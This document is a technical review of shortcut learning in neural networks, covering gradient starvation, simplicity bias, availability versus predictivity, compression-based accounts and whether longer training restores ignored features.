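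Puli and colleagues say the 2021 analysis shows that a model can depend more on an imperfect feature than on a perfect one. In the theorem's matrix, however, the stronger feature is the perfect one.

The reversed example is too small to predict how a real network behaves. Its counterexample makes up half of the data, whereas a minority group may be 1% or less, and a real network has many other features it can use to fit that group. But the example does mean that the theorem alone cannot explain why a network trained on CelebA relies on gender when hair colour would always give the right answer.

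### Features that many examples share

Puli and colleagues also object to Lemma 1, which assumes that each feature belongs almost entirely to one example, so that the gradients of any two examples are nearly at right angles. They check the assumption on a simple task with a linear model, where an example's gradient is its input. One input coordinate holds a shortcut of size 10, another holds a core feature of size 1, and the rest are random noise. Two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of 100 + 1 plus a contribution from the noise. For about half of such pairs, the noise contribution is positive and the inner product exceeds 101, but the lemma requires it to be close to zero.

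An inner product can be large just because the inputs are large, so the angle between two inputs is a fairer test of whether they are nearly orthogonal. In one of the paper's experiments, which uses 300 coordinates, the squared length of a typical input is about 400. The typical inner product is about a quarter of that, so the inputs are still far from orthogonal.

The problem extends beyond this task. A feature's squared weights across all examples add up to 1, so a feature that appears equally in 10,000 examples has a weight of only 0.01 in each. Lemma 1 requires every feature to have a weight close to 1 in one example and close to 0 in the others. The theorem covers almost the opposite case from the informal account of starvation, which is about widely shared features, such as the arrows and positions that appear on every page of the chess book.

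Pezeshki and colleagues say the same reasoning extends to more than two features, taken in pairs, but they don't prove it. For more than two classes, they show how to rewrite the loss in dual form and test the idea in experiments, but they don't state a matching theorem.

### Do the features stay fixed?

Unlike real networks, the linearised network cannot change its features during training. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that it is established practice to analyse a simplified network and then test the conclusions on standard ones. They add that the networks in all their experiments were trained in the ordinary way, with features free to change.

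This is a reasonable defence of the approach, but it supports the penalty more than the theorem. The experiments show that penalising large logits often helps ordinary networks. They don't measure whether stronger features lower the responses to weaker ones in those networks. The penalty could also work for another reason. Puli and colleagues find that it succeeds on their linear task, where Lemma 1 fails, and they attribute this to the penalty making the margins more equal across examples. Their objection does not affect the derivation of the penalty, which does not use Lemma 1.

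*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) raises a further doubt about the linear approximation. Earlier work had shown that, in regression with squared loss, as a network gets wider, its kernel approaches a fixed one and stays close to it throughout training. The 2025 paper proves that this convergence fails for classification with cross-entropy.

A likely reason is that cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits upwards, so the weights eventually move far from where they started. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the final logits finite. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict the 2021 theorem, but it makes the approximation harder to justify for networks trained to very low loss with little or no weight decay.

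### Singular directions and recognisable features

The 2018 set-up shows how singular directions can differ from recognisable features, because its two features are known in advance. In a linear model with features of equal size and λ = 0.1, the strong singular direction is the common feature plus 0.11 times the rare one, and the weak direction is the rare feature minus 0.11 times the common one. A theorem about the response to the weak direction therefore doesn't automatically apply to the response to the rare feature.

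Singular value decomposition also does not fix the sign of each direction. Reversing a direction reverses the sign of the response, so a falling response becomes a rising one. The definition of starvation therefore needs a rule for choosing signs, such as making every final response positive, but it does not include one. The matrix in the theorem fixes the signs for two nearly separate features.

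The word "strength" can also mislead. Şirin and colleagues treat strong features as both highly correlated with the label and simple. In the definition, strength is only the size of a direction in the gradient matrix. Agreement with the label appears separately, in the signs of the feature's weights across examples, so a very strong feature can still point towards the wrong label half the time. The definition does not measure simplicity at all.

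### A weaker bound with fewer assumptions

A much simpler argument applies to ordinary networks. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) studies classifiers for microscope slides, each of which consists of many small image patches with a single label for the whole slide. The classifier adds the outputs of two branches, one based on the statistics of the patches and the other on their spatial arrangement. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for the spatial branch satisfies

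size of gradient ≤ (root-mean-square error) × (root-mean-square sensitivity).

The error is again the probability given to the wrong class. The sensitivity is how much the spatial branch's output changes when its weights change slightly.

The bound follows from the chain rule and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. It doesn't require weight decay, a linear approximation or any assumption about how the examples overlap. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 50% on every slide, the gradient can be as large as half the sensitivity. At 99%, it can be at most a hundredth of the sensitivity, regardless of which branch produced the confidence.

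This bound is closer to the informal idea of starvation than either theorem, but it establishes less. It holds equally for both branches, so it cannot explain why one learns more than the other. It limits the gradient at any given moment but not the total amount learned, because a small gradient can add up over long training.

The paper uses the bound to support a design that freezes the statistical branch while the spatial branch learns from the remaining errors. Freezing gives the spatial branch a stable target, but if the statistical branch already fits the training slides almost perfectly, little error remains for the spatial branch to learn from.

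## Which feature does a network learn first?

Gradient starvation explains why a feature stays weak once a network can fit its labels with another one, but not why the network learned that other feature first. A feature could come first because it occurs in more examples, takes up more of the input, predicts the label more reliably, needs only a simple rule, or suits the network's architecture. Real photographs mix these causes. In a picture of a bird on a lake, the water covers more pixels than the bird and is probably also easier to recognise. Much of the evidence therefore comes from artificial data, where researchers can change one property at a time.

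### Frequency and size

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculate how frequency and size affect learning in a linear network. They treat the training data as a set of clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the network learns to respond to each cluster at a speed proportional to

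variance within clusters + share of the data × (size of the centre)².

The variance term is the same for every cluster, so the order in which the network learns them depends on each cluster's share of the data and the size of its centre. Doubling the size of the centre has the same effect as quadrupling the share.

Their solution for squared loss also gives the end of training. With labels of 1 and -1, the size of the network's output at a cluster's centre is

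share × size² / (variance + share × size²).

Suppose every centre has size 1, a majority cluster holds 47.5% of the data and a minority cluster holds 2.5%. If the variance is 0.1, the output is 0.83 for the majority cluster and 0.20 for the minority. If the variance is 0.001, the outputs are almost 1 and 0.96. Frequency affects the speed of learning in both cases, but it greatly affects the final result only when the examples within a cluster vary widely.

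The network responds weakly to the rare cluster because that cluster is rare, regardless of what the network has learned about the common one. In the formula, enlarging the centre of one cluster doesn't change the output for any other cluster, so this imbalance is not starvation.

Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained image network on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They measured how closely different labellings of the images matched the patterns the network learns fastest. A labelling based on the shortcut matched better than the true labels. This is weaker evidence than the calculation, because they chose the shortcut labelling by inspecting the network's predictions.

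### Simple rules and complex rules

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. For their linear feature, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between -1 and -0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For a five-slab feature, the two classes alternate in five bands of values, so the boundary needs four pieces. A seven-slab feature needs six. Each of these features alone is enough for 100% accuracy.

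Their synthetic datasets usually have 50 features, one simpler than all the rest. They rotate the data so that no feature lines up with a single input to the network. After training, they take either the simplest feature or all the complex ones together, and replace its or their values in each test example with values drawn at random from the data. The network depended on what they replaced if its performance falls to chance, and ignored it if performance stays the same.

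The scores in the table measure how well the network ranks one class above the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Simplest feature | Complex features | Score after randomising the simplest | Score after randomising all the complex ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Five-slab | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab | Seven-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | Photograph of a vehicle | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

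When Shah and colleagues randomised all the complex features, even the logits barely changed. Neither kind of feature in the second row is linear, so the networks were not just favouring straight boundaries over bent ones. In another test, a network with 2,000 hidden units used one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. Changing the optimiser, the activation function, the dropout rate, the weight decay or the scale of the starting weights made no difference.

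The digits and vehicles come from two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each picture has a digit above a photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks classified these pictures almost perfectly using only the digits. One of the four, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. This test is less controlled than the synthetic ones because the digits were also slightly more reliable than the photographs and are bright strokes on a plain background. Shah and colleagues also stopped each run once the training loss fell below 0.01, so the networks had little time to keep learning after they had fitted the labels.

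*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes part of this result. It treats a network's top-ranked spectral components as its important features and reports that networks do not ignore the photographs. The disagreement is partly about whether a network has learned a feature or uses it in its predictions.

### How the linear feature gets ahead

Shah and colleagues prove a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and fixed output weights, trained on hinge loss. The first input, the linear feature, equals the label. The second is a three-slab feature, which is 0 for the negative class and either 1 or -1, with equal probability, for the positive class. The remaining inputs are noise. After a small, fixed number of steps, the network makes almost no errors on new data. With d inputs, its weights on the linear feature are roughly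 √d times as large as its weights on the slab feature, and the slab weights have hardly changed since the start of training.

The slab weights stay small because the pushes on them cancel. Among the positive examples, half push a hidden unit's slab weight up and half push it down, while the negative examples don't push it at all. The pushes fail to cancel only if the unit already responds more often to one sign of the slab feature than to the other, and at the start that difference is tiny. For the linear feature, the label times the feature value is always 1, so every example pushes in the same direction. The shrinking error cannot explain why the slab weights stay small, because the proof shows that every training example still has a margin below 1 during these steps, and hinge loss gives all such examples the same error of 1.

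Once the linear feature has brought every margin to 1, the hinge loss is zero and the slab weights receive no gradient. In this example, cancellation determines which feature is learned first, and starvation can then stop the network from learning the slabs.

The five-slab and seven-slab features have a similar disadvantage, because Shah and colleagues arranged the bands so that the two classes have the same average and variance. According to *Position* (2026), Refinetti and colleagues (2023) found that networks first learn differences between class averages, then differences in covariance, and only later more complicated statistics. The linear feature's average differs between the classes, so a network can detect it at the earliest stage.

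A network that already uses complex features can still learn a simple one, so which feature came first is not all that matters. Shah and colleagues trained networks on seven-slab features and then added a linear feature to the data. A network that started from the fully trained weights kept using the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. When the researchers blended the trained weights with at least as large a share of random ones, the network ended up using only the linear feature. Blocking was much stronger in Kamin's rats. Shah and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network still had some training loss, which would have left a gradient for the new feature.

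### When the simple feature is less accurate

A few counterexamples to a shortcut can produce a large gradient, as the worked example showed, but the network may still not learn the core feature from them. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative in 10% of examples, so a rule based on it could be at most 95% accurate. A rule based on any one of the 49 seven-slab features could still reach 100%.

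They tried 180 combinations of training settings on each of six networks and kept the best combination for each. The resulting networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the linear feature alone can produce. The networks had evidently memorised most of the difficult examples instead of learning a slab feature that would have classified them all.

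In a noisier version, where the linear feature allowed only 75% accuracy, combining ten networks in an ensemble did not help. The ensemble still scored 75%, because all ten networks relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes. When every feature was equally complex, separately trained networks relied on different ones, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

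Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, did not help either. On the pictures of digits and vehicles, it raised accuracy against such attacks from about zero to between 98% and 99%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the vehicles. In one of their tables, the column for randomised vehicles probably refers to the digits instead. It shows accuracy near 50%, which would mean the networks relied on the vehicles, but it shows similar figures for ordinary training, which contradicts the main experiment. On synthetic data, adversarially trained networks used several five-slab features but no seven-slab ones.

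### Availability against predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how well it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. Each of their synthetic examples has a core value, whose sign matches the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut value, whose sign matches it between 50% and 90% of the time. They control availability by multiplying each value by a chosen factor before spreading it across 100 inputs.

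The two values are correlated, so even an ideal classifier would rely somewhat on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best linear classifier. A bias of zero means that the network uses the shortcut as much as it should, and the maximum is 1.

The standard network had eight layers and learned from 3,200 examples. When the two features were equally predictive, it favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, it favoured the more available feature (the shortcut) even when the other (the core feature) was more accurate. Deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the shortcut in a setting where it was 64 times larger than the core feature but only 85% predictive. Passing the core feature through extra random layers before it reached the network also increased the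 bias.

The same happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably than the square's. All these experiments used squared loss, so the preference for available features doesn't depend on cross-entropy.

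Networks without nonlinear activations had little bias, whereas the linear model in the earlier worked example gave the larger feature nine tenths of the margin. The two features in that example always agreed, so many combinations of weights fitted the data equally well, and the features' sizes determined which combination gradient descent reached. In the experiments, the features often disagreed, so only one combination was best under squared loss. Making a feature 64 times larger makes its best weight 64 times smaller, so a linear model's final predictions stay the same, although it may reach them at a different speed.

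Hermann and colleagues also analyse a very wide network with one hidden layer. With a linear activation, its kernel shows no bias towards the more available feature. With an approximate ReLU kernel, the network relies more on whichever feature has the larger product of

amplification × distance of the class average from zero.

In this set-up, a feature that is 90% predictive has an average of 1.28, and one that is 85% predictive has an average of 1.04. By this rule, the network learns the less accurate feature first if it is more than 1.24 times as large. A feature that is only 60% predictive would have to be about five times as large.

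These thresholds are only rough guides. The proof assumes that examples hardly vary within each class, but if so, both features would be almost perfectly predictive. Lim and colleagues call that assumption risky for real data. The difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of reliance, so the result gives the direction of the bias but not a useful estimate of its size.

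Hermann and colleagues found more practical evidence in real images. They trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background did. The networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would. They relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, turned the background grey or added noise to it. Networks pretrained on a large image collection showed a similar pattern.

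Hermann and colleagues object that the 2021 theory's notion of strength mixes predictivity with availability. This is a fair criticism of how people often use the word, but the theory's formal definition of strength doesn't depend on the labels, so it is closer to availability alone.

### What counts as simple?

Shah's measure works only when researchers already know the features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, offer a definition that doesn't require features made by hand. A network shows their form of simplicity bias if three conditions hold:

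- A small number of directions in the input space almost completely determine its output.
- Replacing everything outside those directions with values from another example hardly changes the output.
- A separate network can still achieve high accuracy using only what lies outside those directions.

The last condition is what makes this a bias, because a network that discards useless information has lost nothing.

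To test this on real images, Morwani and colleagues took a pretrained network that describes each image with 2,048 numbers and trained a small classifier on those numbers. For a two-class version of Imagenette, one direction in the space of those numbers was almost enough to classify the images. Swapping everything else between images lowered accuracy only from 93.1% to 89.9%, while swapping that direction lowered it to 49.5%. On Waterbirds, keeping three directions and swapping the rest lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 91.5%. Swapping the rest still changed the logits by 25% to 39% across the four datasets in the study, so the classifiers did not ignore it entirely.

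They also prove that such a bias can arise in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained on cross-entropy. Suppose the inputs are independent within each class and exactly one of them separates the classes with a single threshold. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, the network depends only on that input, no matter how many others could also determine the label with a more complex boundary. Unlike the 2021 theorem on starvation, this result allows the hidden units to change substantially during training.

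This explanation also differs from starvation. The network approaches the max-margin solution, which under these conditions uses only the linear input. Shah and colleagues describe simplicity bias as coming at the expense of margin, but they mean the distance between the examples and the boundary in input space. The two claims are compatible because a network can have the largest possible margin in its output even when its boundary is close to the examples.

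The two definitions of simplicity can conflict. A network that used only one seven-slab feature would depend on a single direction, so it would be as simple by Morwani's definition as a network that used only the linear feature. But the slab feature is far more complex than the linear one by Shah's measure.

Researchers define simple features in many other ways. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several, including features that vary slowly, features that smaller models can learn, and features that are easy to read from an untrained network, and concludes that there is no consensus. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also says that the existing definitions are not equivalent. *Position* questions whether simplicity itself determines what networks learn, since they may just learn the most frequent patterns, which may happen to be simple in most datasets. However, frequency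 cannot explain Shah's synthetic results, because both the simple and the complex features are informative in every example.

### Simplicity as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of feature by the cost of describing the data. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of images that they already have. You could send a model that predicts the labels, followed by corrections for whatever it gets wrong. The total number of bits is

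bits for the model + number of examples × average bits per label.

A shortcut model takes few bits to describe but leaves more to correct. A complex model costs more at first and saves bits on every example. The complex model becomes cheaper once the number of examples exceeds

extra bits for the complex model / bits saved per label.

Suppose the complex model is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The table shows how many examples would justify switching to the complex model.

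| Accuracy of the shortcut | Bits saved per label | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | about 1,230 |
| 90% | 0.47 | about 2,130 |
| 99% | 0.08 | about 12,400 |
| 100% | 0 | no number is enough |

More data should therefore help when the core feature is complex but more accurate than the shortcut, and hurt when the most accurate solution uses a complex feature that won't be reliable in other settings. In the second case, a limited dataset keeps the network from learning the complex feature, because there are too few examples to justify learning it.

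Marty and colleagues tested both predictions by training networks to tell whether the handwritten digit in a coloured image was below 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always predicted the correct label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. Small networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more.

In the other experiment, shape predicted the label only 85% of the time, and colour alone did not predict it at all. Each image also had a pattern in its last column of pixels, drawn from one of two sets of 50. The set determined which label each colour indicated, so a network that memorised all 100 patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. Networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but on the patterns and colour when trained on more. A network that relied on the patterns would fail on images with unfamiliar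 ones.

The researchers predicted the switching points from the number of bits needed to describe each model. To estimate that number, they trained networks on versions of the data where only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples before the network had mastered the feature. Across many settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks shifted gradually, probably because they could use both features for a while.

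This method measures simplicity by how few examples a network needs to learn a feature. It can predict when a network will move from colour to shape, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn. It doesn't explain the effect of size either. Multiplying a feature by 64 adds almost nothing to the length of an ideal description, yet Hermann's experiments show that it can change which feature a network uses. Marty's estimate could reflect that change only because it comes from the network's learning curve.

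The compression account could also explain why networks kept using Shah's noisy linear feature. That feature leaves one label in ten undetermined, and each of those labels takes one bit to specify. With 40,000 training examples, a perfect slab feature would save 4,000 bits. If learning the slab rule takes more bits than that, using the linear feature takes fewer bits overall. Neither study measured how many bits the slab rule takes, so this is only a possible explanation.

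Compression and starvation predict different effects from adding data. Compression concerns which solution has the shortest description, not how gradients change during training. Starvation depends on the errors that remain on the training examples. In the worked example, using ten times as many examples in the same proportions would leave the equations unchanged, so starvation alone doesn't explain why a network would switch features. But Marty's networks did switch, even though colour remained 75% accurate. One likely reason is that a network can memorise a few exceptions to a shortcut, but thousands are harder to fit without learning the digit's shape.

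The accounts make the same prediction when the shortcut is always right, because a second feature then saves no bits and receives little gradient once the network has fitted the labels. Marty and colleagues measured accuracy and reliance on each feature but not gradients, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether starvation delays the switch when the shortcut is sometimes wrong.

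## Does longer training bring the ignored feature back?

Longer training can bring an ignored feature back if some training examples contradict the shortcut and the network has no easier way to fit them. If the shortcut is right on every training example, more training changes little. If a fixed dataset contains only a few counterexamples, the network may memorise them over repeated passes without learning the ignored feature.

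### When the shortcut is never wrong

In the crescents problem, horizontal position classified every point correctly, and training for 10,000 steps didn't restore the curved boundary. The linear model with features of sizes 3 and 1 behaves similarly. Its margin grows roughly as log(10t), so it reaches about 16 after a million units of time. The weak feature's contribution rises from 0.5 at time 15.2 to 1.6, which is still only a tenth of the margin.

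Longer training increases the model's confidence without changing the balance between the features. If the strong feature reverses at test time, the logit falls from -4 after 15.2 units of training time to about -13 after a million, so the model assigns more probability to the wrong answer.

Adding a second layer makes this worse. If both contributions start at 0.01, the weak feature supplies 1.6% of the margin when the strong one contributes 5. Its share has fallen to 0.6% by the time the strong feature contributes 20, which takes millions of units of time.

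### Fresh examples at every step

LaBonte and Muthukumar study a shortcut that is sometimes wrong, in a network trained on a new batch of examples at every step, so that memorising them doesn't help. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or -1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and -1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third value is the shortcut. It equals the label except in the minority group, which makes up a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining values are random.

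The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs. Both layers are trained on cross-entropy with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases.

In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's outgoing weight. From then on, the two weights reinforce each other.

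In the next phase, the weights on the shortcut and the core feature both grow roughly exponentially, but the shortcut gets an additional push that is about √d times as large as the core feature's. With d = 10,000 input values, that is a factor of 100. The errors are still close to 0.5, so starvation doesn't explain why the shortcut gets ahead.

Starvation begins in the last phase, which takes up most of the training. The shortcut now gives majority examples a large positive margin and minority examples a negative margin of about the same size. Growth in the core feature's weight shrinks by a factor of roughly

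exp(-average margin),

where the average is over the margins that the shortcut gives to majority examples of the two classes. At an average margin of 5, this factor is about 0.007.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem covers a minority group that becomes rarer as d grows, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log(d). If the network trains for about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, then with high probability its accuracy approaches 1 on the majority group and 0 on the minority group.

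This result covers a case that the 2021 theorem on starvation leaves out, in which the core feature is always right and the dominant feature is sometimes wrong. It also applies to a network whose features change during training. But it describes the network at only one point in training, so it doesn't rule out later recovery. Its condition on λ also doesn't give a threshold for any particular dataset, because the result applies only as d grows without limit, and 1/log(d) falls slowly, from 0.22 for 100 inputs to 0.07 for a million.

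### How long recovery takes

If λ stays constant, the minority examples eventually stop the shortcut from growing. In the last phase, the change in the shortcut's weight is proportional to

1 - λ - sigmoid(average margin),

which reaches zero when the average margin is log((1 - λ)/λ). The error is then λ on a majority example and 1 - λ on a minority example. Since the minority makes up a fraction λ of the data, the average error is 2λ(1 - λ), and each group contributes half of it. As long as new minority examples keep arriving, this error doesn't go away, and it continues to push the network towards the core feature.

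LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and batches of 5,000 examples. When λ was large enough, the weight on the shortcut rose and then fell, and several units learned the core feature around step 500. In similar runs with 50 hidden units, the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. They call this evidence preliminary and have no full proof for constant λ.

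They do have a formula for a simplified model with a single hidden unit, which starts with the shortcut already at its balance point. If w is the starting weight on the core feature and γ = log((1 - λ)/λ), the core feature overtakes the shortcut after about

log(√γ/w) / (2λ(1 - λ)γ)

units of time, where one unit is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table gives the results for w = 0.01.

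| Minority share | Margin from the shortcut | Average error | Time until the core feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.18 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.020 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.002 | 404 |

Cutting the minority share tenfold makes the wait about five to seven times longer. The starting weight matters much less. With a 1% minority, cutting the starting weight tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, lengthens the wait from 59 to 84.

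These times show how recovery depends on the minority share, but they don't predict when a full network will recover. They leave out the time the shortcut takes to reach its balance point. The simplified model also uses one unit for both features, so the outgoing weight the shortcut has built up speeds the core feature's growth too, but in the simulations different units learned the two features. In a run with a 10% minority and 100 inputs, the core feature was still heavily suppressed in the last phase that LaBonte and Muthukumar plot.

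*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had earlier found the same pattern with harder features. In some of its experiments, the core feature was the product of 10 input values and the shortcut was the product of 4 others. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units, trained on unlimited fresh data, eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time.

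Qiu and colleagues report four main findings about how the network gets there:

- Shortcuts delay the core feature, and simpler or more reliable ones delay it more. The delay changes little until the shortcut's reliability passes some threshold, and then rises sharply. Even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature causes a substantial delay.
- Separate groups of hidden units learn the two features.
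- The network doesn't always finish learning the shortcut before it starts on the core feature. With features that it can learn in small stages, it learned both at once.
- The network keeps the shortcut after it has learned the core feature, especially when the shortcut is very reliable.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove a version of the delay for their own task. Their evidence that separate groups of units exist and that the shortcut survives comes from simulations.

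Qiu and colleagues also calculate how much a learned shortcut weakens the gradient for the core feature. If the network makes the best possible use of the shortcut and hasn't yet learned the core feature, the gradient is 4λ(1 - λ) times what it would be without the shortcut. This factor is the average error, 2λ(1 - λ), divided by the initial error of 0.5. It is 36% for a 10% minority, 4% for a 1% minority and 0.4% for a 0.1% minority.

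The same approach explains why the shortcut survives. For any given contribution from the core feature, some contribution from the shortcut minimises the loss. With a 1% minority, the shortcut's contribution is 4.6 when the core feature contributes nothing, and it falls towards 2.3 as the core feature's contribution grows. The 2.3 limit comes from minimising Qiu and colleagues' loss for a fixed, large core contribution, although they write that the limit is zero. A network can therefore classify every minority example correctly and still use the shortcut. The slowdown also eases over time, with the gradient for the core feature rising from 4% of its normal size to about 20%.

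Qiu and colleagues found that the shortcuts that slow learning when training data are unlimited also lower final performance when data are limited.

### Where gradient descent is heading

With a fixed dataset, we can ask where training would end if it went on forever. The linear model with features of sizes 3 and 1 is again a simple case. Suppose the strong feature is the shortcut and is wrong on one example in a hundred.

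At time 15, the shortcut contributes about 3.8 to the logit and the core feature about 0.7, so the margin on a minority example is about -3. The core feature's contribution keeps growing because the error on minority examples is still close to 1. It overtakes the shortcut's contribution at roughly time 150, and the model then classifies everything correctly. The shortcut's contribution then settles near 2.3, while the core feature's grows like log(t) without limit.

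In this example, longer training brings the ignored feature back. The max-margin solution has a weight of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the shortcut, because any weight on the shortcut, positive or negative, lowers the margin on one of the two groups. Training approaches this solution slowly, and the shortcut makes up an ever smaller part of the model but never disappears.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that this tendency is general. For a linear model trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, with separable data and a small enough step size, the weights at step t are

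(max-margin weights) × log(t) + remainder.

The remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset, so the first term eventually dominates. In the example, the shortcut's lasting contribution of 2.3 is part of the remainder.

The error on a well-classified example is close to exp(-margin), so an example with a margin of 5 has about 150 times the error of one with a margin of 10. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, and training keeps adjusting the weights to raise those margins. The total gradient becomes tiny, but it continues to change the balance between features.

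Longer training brings the ignored feature back extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the distance between the model's direction and the max-margin direction typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(t). Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, late training mostly makes the weights larger while slowly rotating them towards the max-margin solution. The model can therefore still be changing when the training loss is very low.

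Larger steps can speed this up. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) study a linear model trained with the exponential loss, a close relative of cross-entropy. When the step size grows to compensate for the vanishing gradient, the gap to the largest possible margin shrinks in proportion to log(t)/√t. After a million steps, that is about 0.014, ignoring constants, compared with 0.07 for the 1/log(t) rate with fixed steps. Larger steps therefore largely overcome the shrinking gradient, but they only take the model to the max-margin solution sooner, which helps only if that solution relies on the core feature.

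The optimiser may also matter. Soudry and colleagues warn that their result is specific to gradient descent and that adaptive methods such as Adam change the outcome. Puli and colleagues, however, cite later proofs that Adam has a similar tendency.

### Fitting the minority with noise

In the example with two features, the model had only one way to fit the minority. Real inputs contain many other details that a model can use to memorise individual examples. Puli and colleagues show how this memorisation can keep a linear model dependent on a shortcut, even though another feature gives the right answer every time.

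They used the same task as in their objection to Lemma 1, with a shortcut of size 10, a core feature of size 1 and, this time, 298 inputs of random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, with the shortcut agreeing with the label 90% of the time, and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed only 10% of the time.

After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, with a training loss of around one billionth. Its test accuracy was still below 40%, with about 90% on examples where the shortcut was right and about 30% on those where it was wrong. The model had used the shortcut to fit the majority of training examples and noise to fit the rest, and the noise did not help it classify new examples where the shortcut was wrong. Puli and colleagues report similar dependence on the shortcut with weight decay and in neural networks.

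Noise can do this because each training example has its own random values, which identify it. Suppose the model's weights are changed by adding, for each minority example, a small multiple of that example's noise times its label. The margins of those examples rise in proportion to the number of noise inputs, while the margins of the other examples change by random amounts that grow only with the square root of that number. With enough noise inputs, the model can therefore classify the minority examples correctly with little change to the majority's margins.

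Whether the max-margin solution uses noise in this way depends on how large the sum of the squared weights would be. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so it needs a weight of only 0.1 to give the majority a margin of 1, which contributes 0.01 to the sum. But this puts the minority at -1, and raising k minority examples to +1 with d noise inputs adds about 4k/d. With 298 noise inputs, that is about 0.13 for 10 minority examples and 1.34 for 100. The full sum is somewhat higher, because the model must also offset the effect of the noise weights on the majority.

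Puli and colleagues turn this comparison into a theorem. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number in the minority, d the number of inputs and B the size of the shortcut. Suppose n is large enough and

- k is less than n/10,
- d is at least C₁ × k × log(3n),
- B is greater than C₂ × √(d/k),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Then, with probability at least 1 - 1/(3n), the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin solution than the core feature does. Accuracy on new minority examples is then no better than chance, and training for longer will not fix it.

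The theorem doesn't clearly cover the experiment. With 1,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, k is about 100, which is at the limit of n/10. The condition on d also requires C₁ to be below about 0.37. By the rough estimate above, using noise to fit 100 minority examples takes larger weights than using the core feature, although a mixture of the two could need smaller weights than either. The model may have relied on the shortcut because it was still far from the max-margin solution, in which case much longer training might have helped. A training loss of one billionth doesn't show that the model was close to that solution, because the loss falls much faster than the direction of the weights converges.

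Earlier explanations emphasised overparameterisation, which means having more weights than training examples. According to Puli and colleagues, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) identified geometric properties of the data that make an overparameterised max-margin classifier give some weight to a shortcut, even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. That weight isn't necessarily harmful, and Puli and colleagues show a case where such a model still reaches 100% test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also studied overparameterised models, but on tasks where the shortcut adds information beyond the core feature, so even an ideal classifier would use it.

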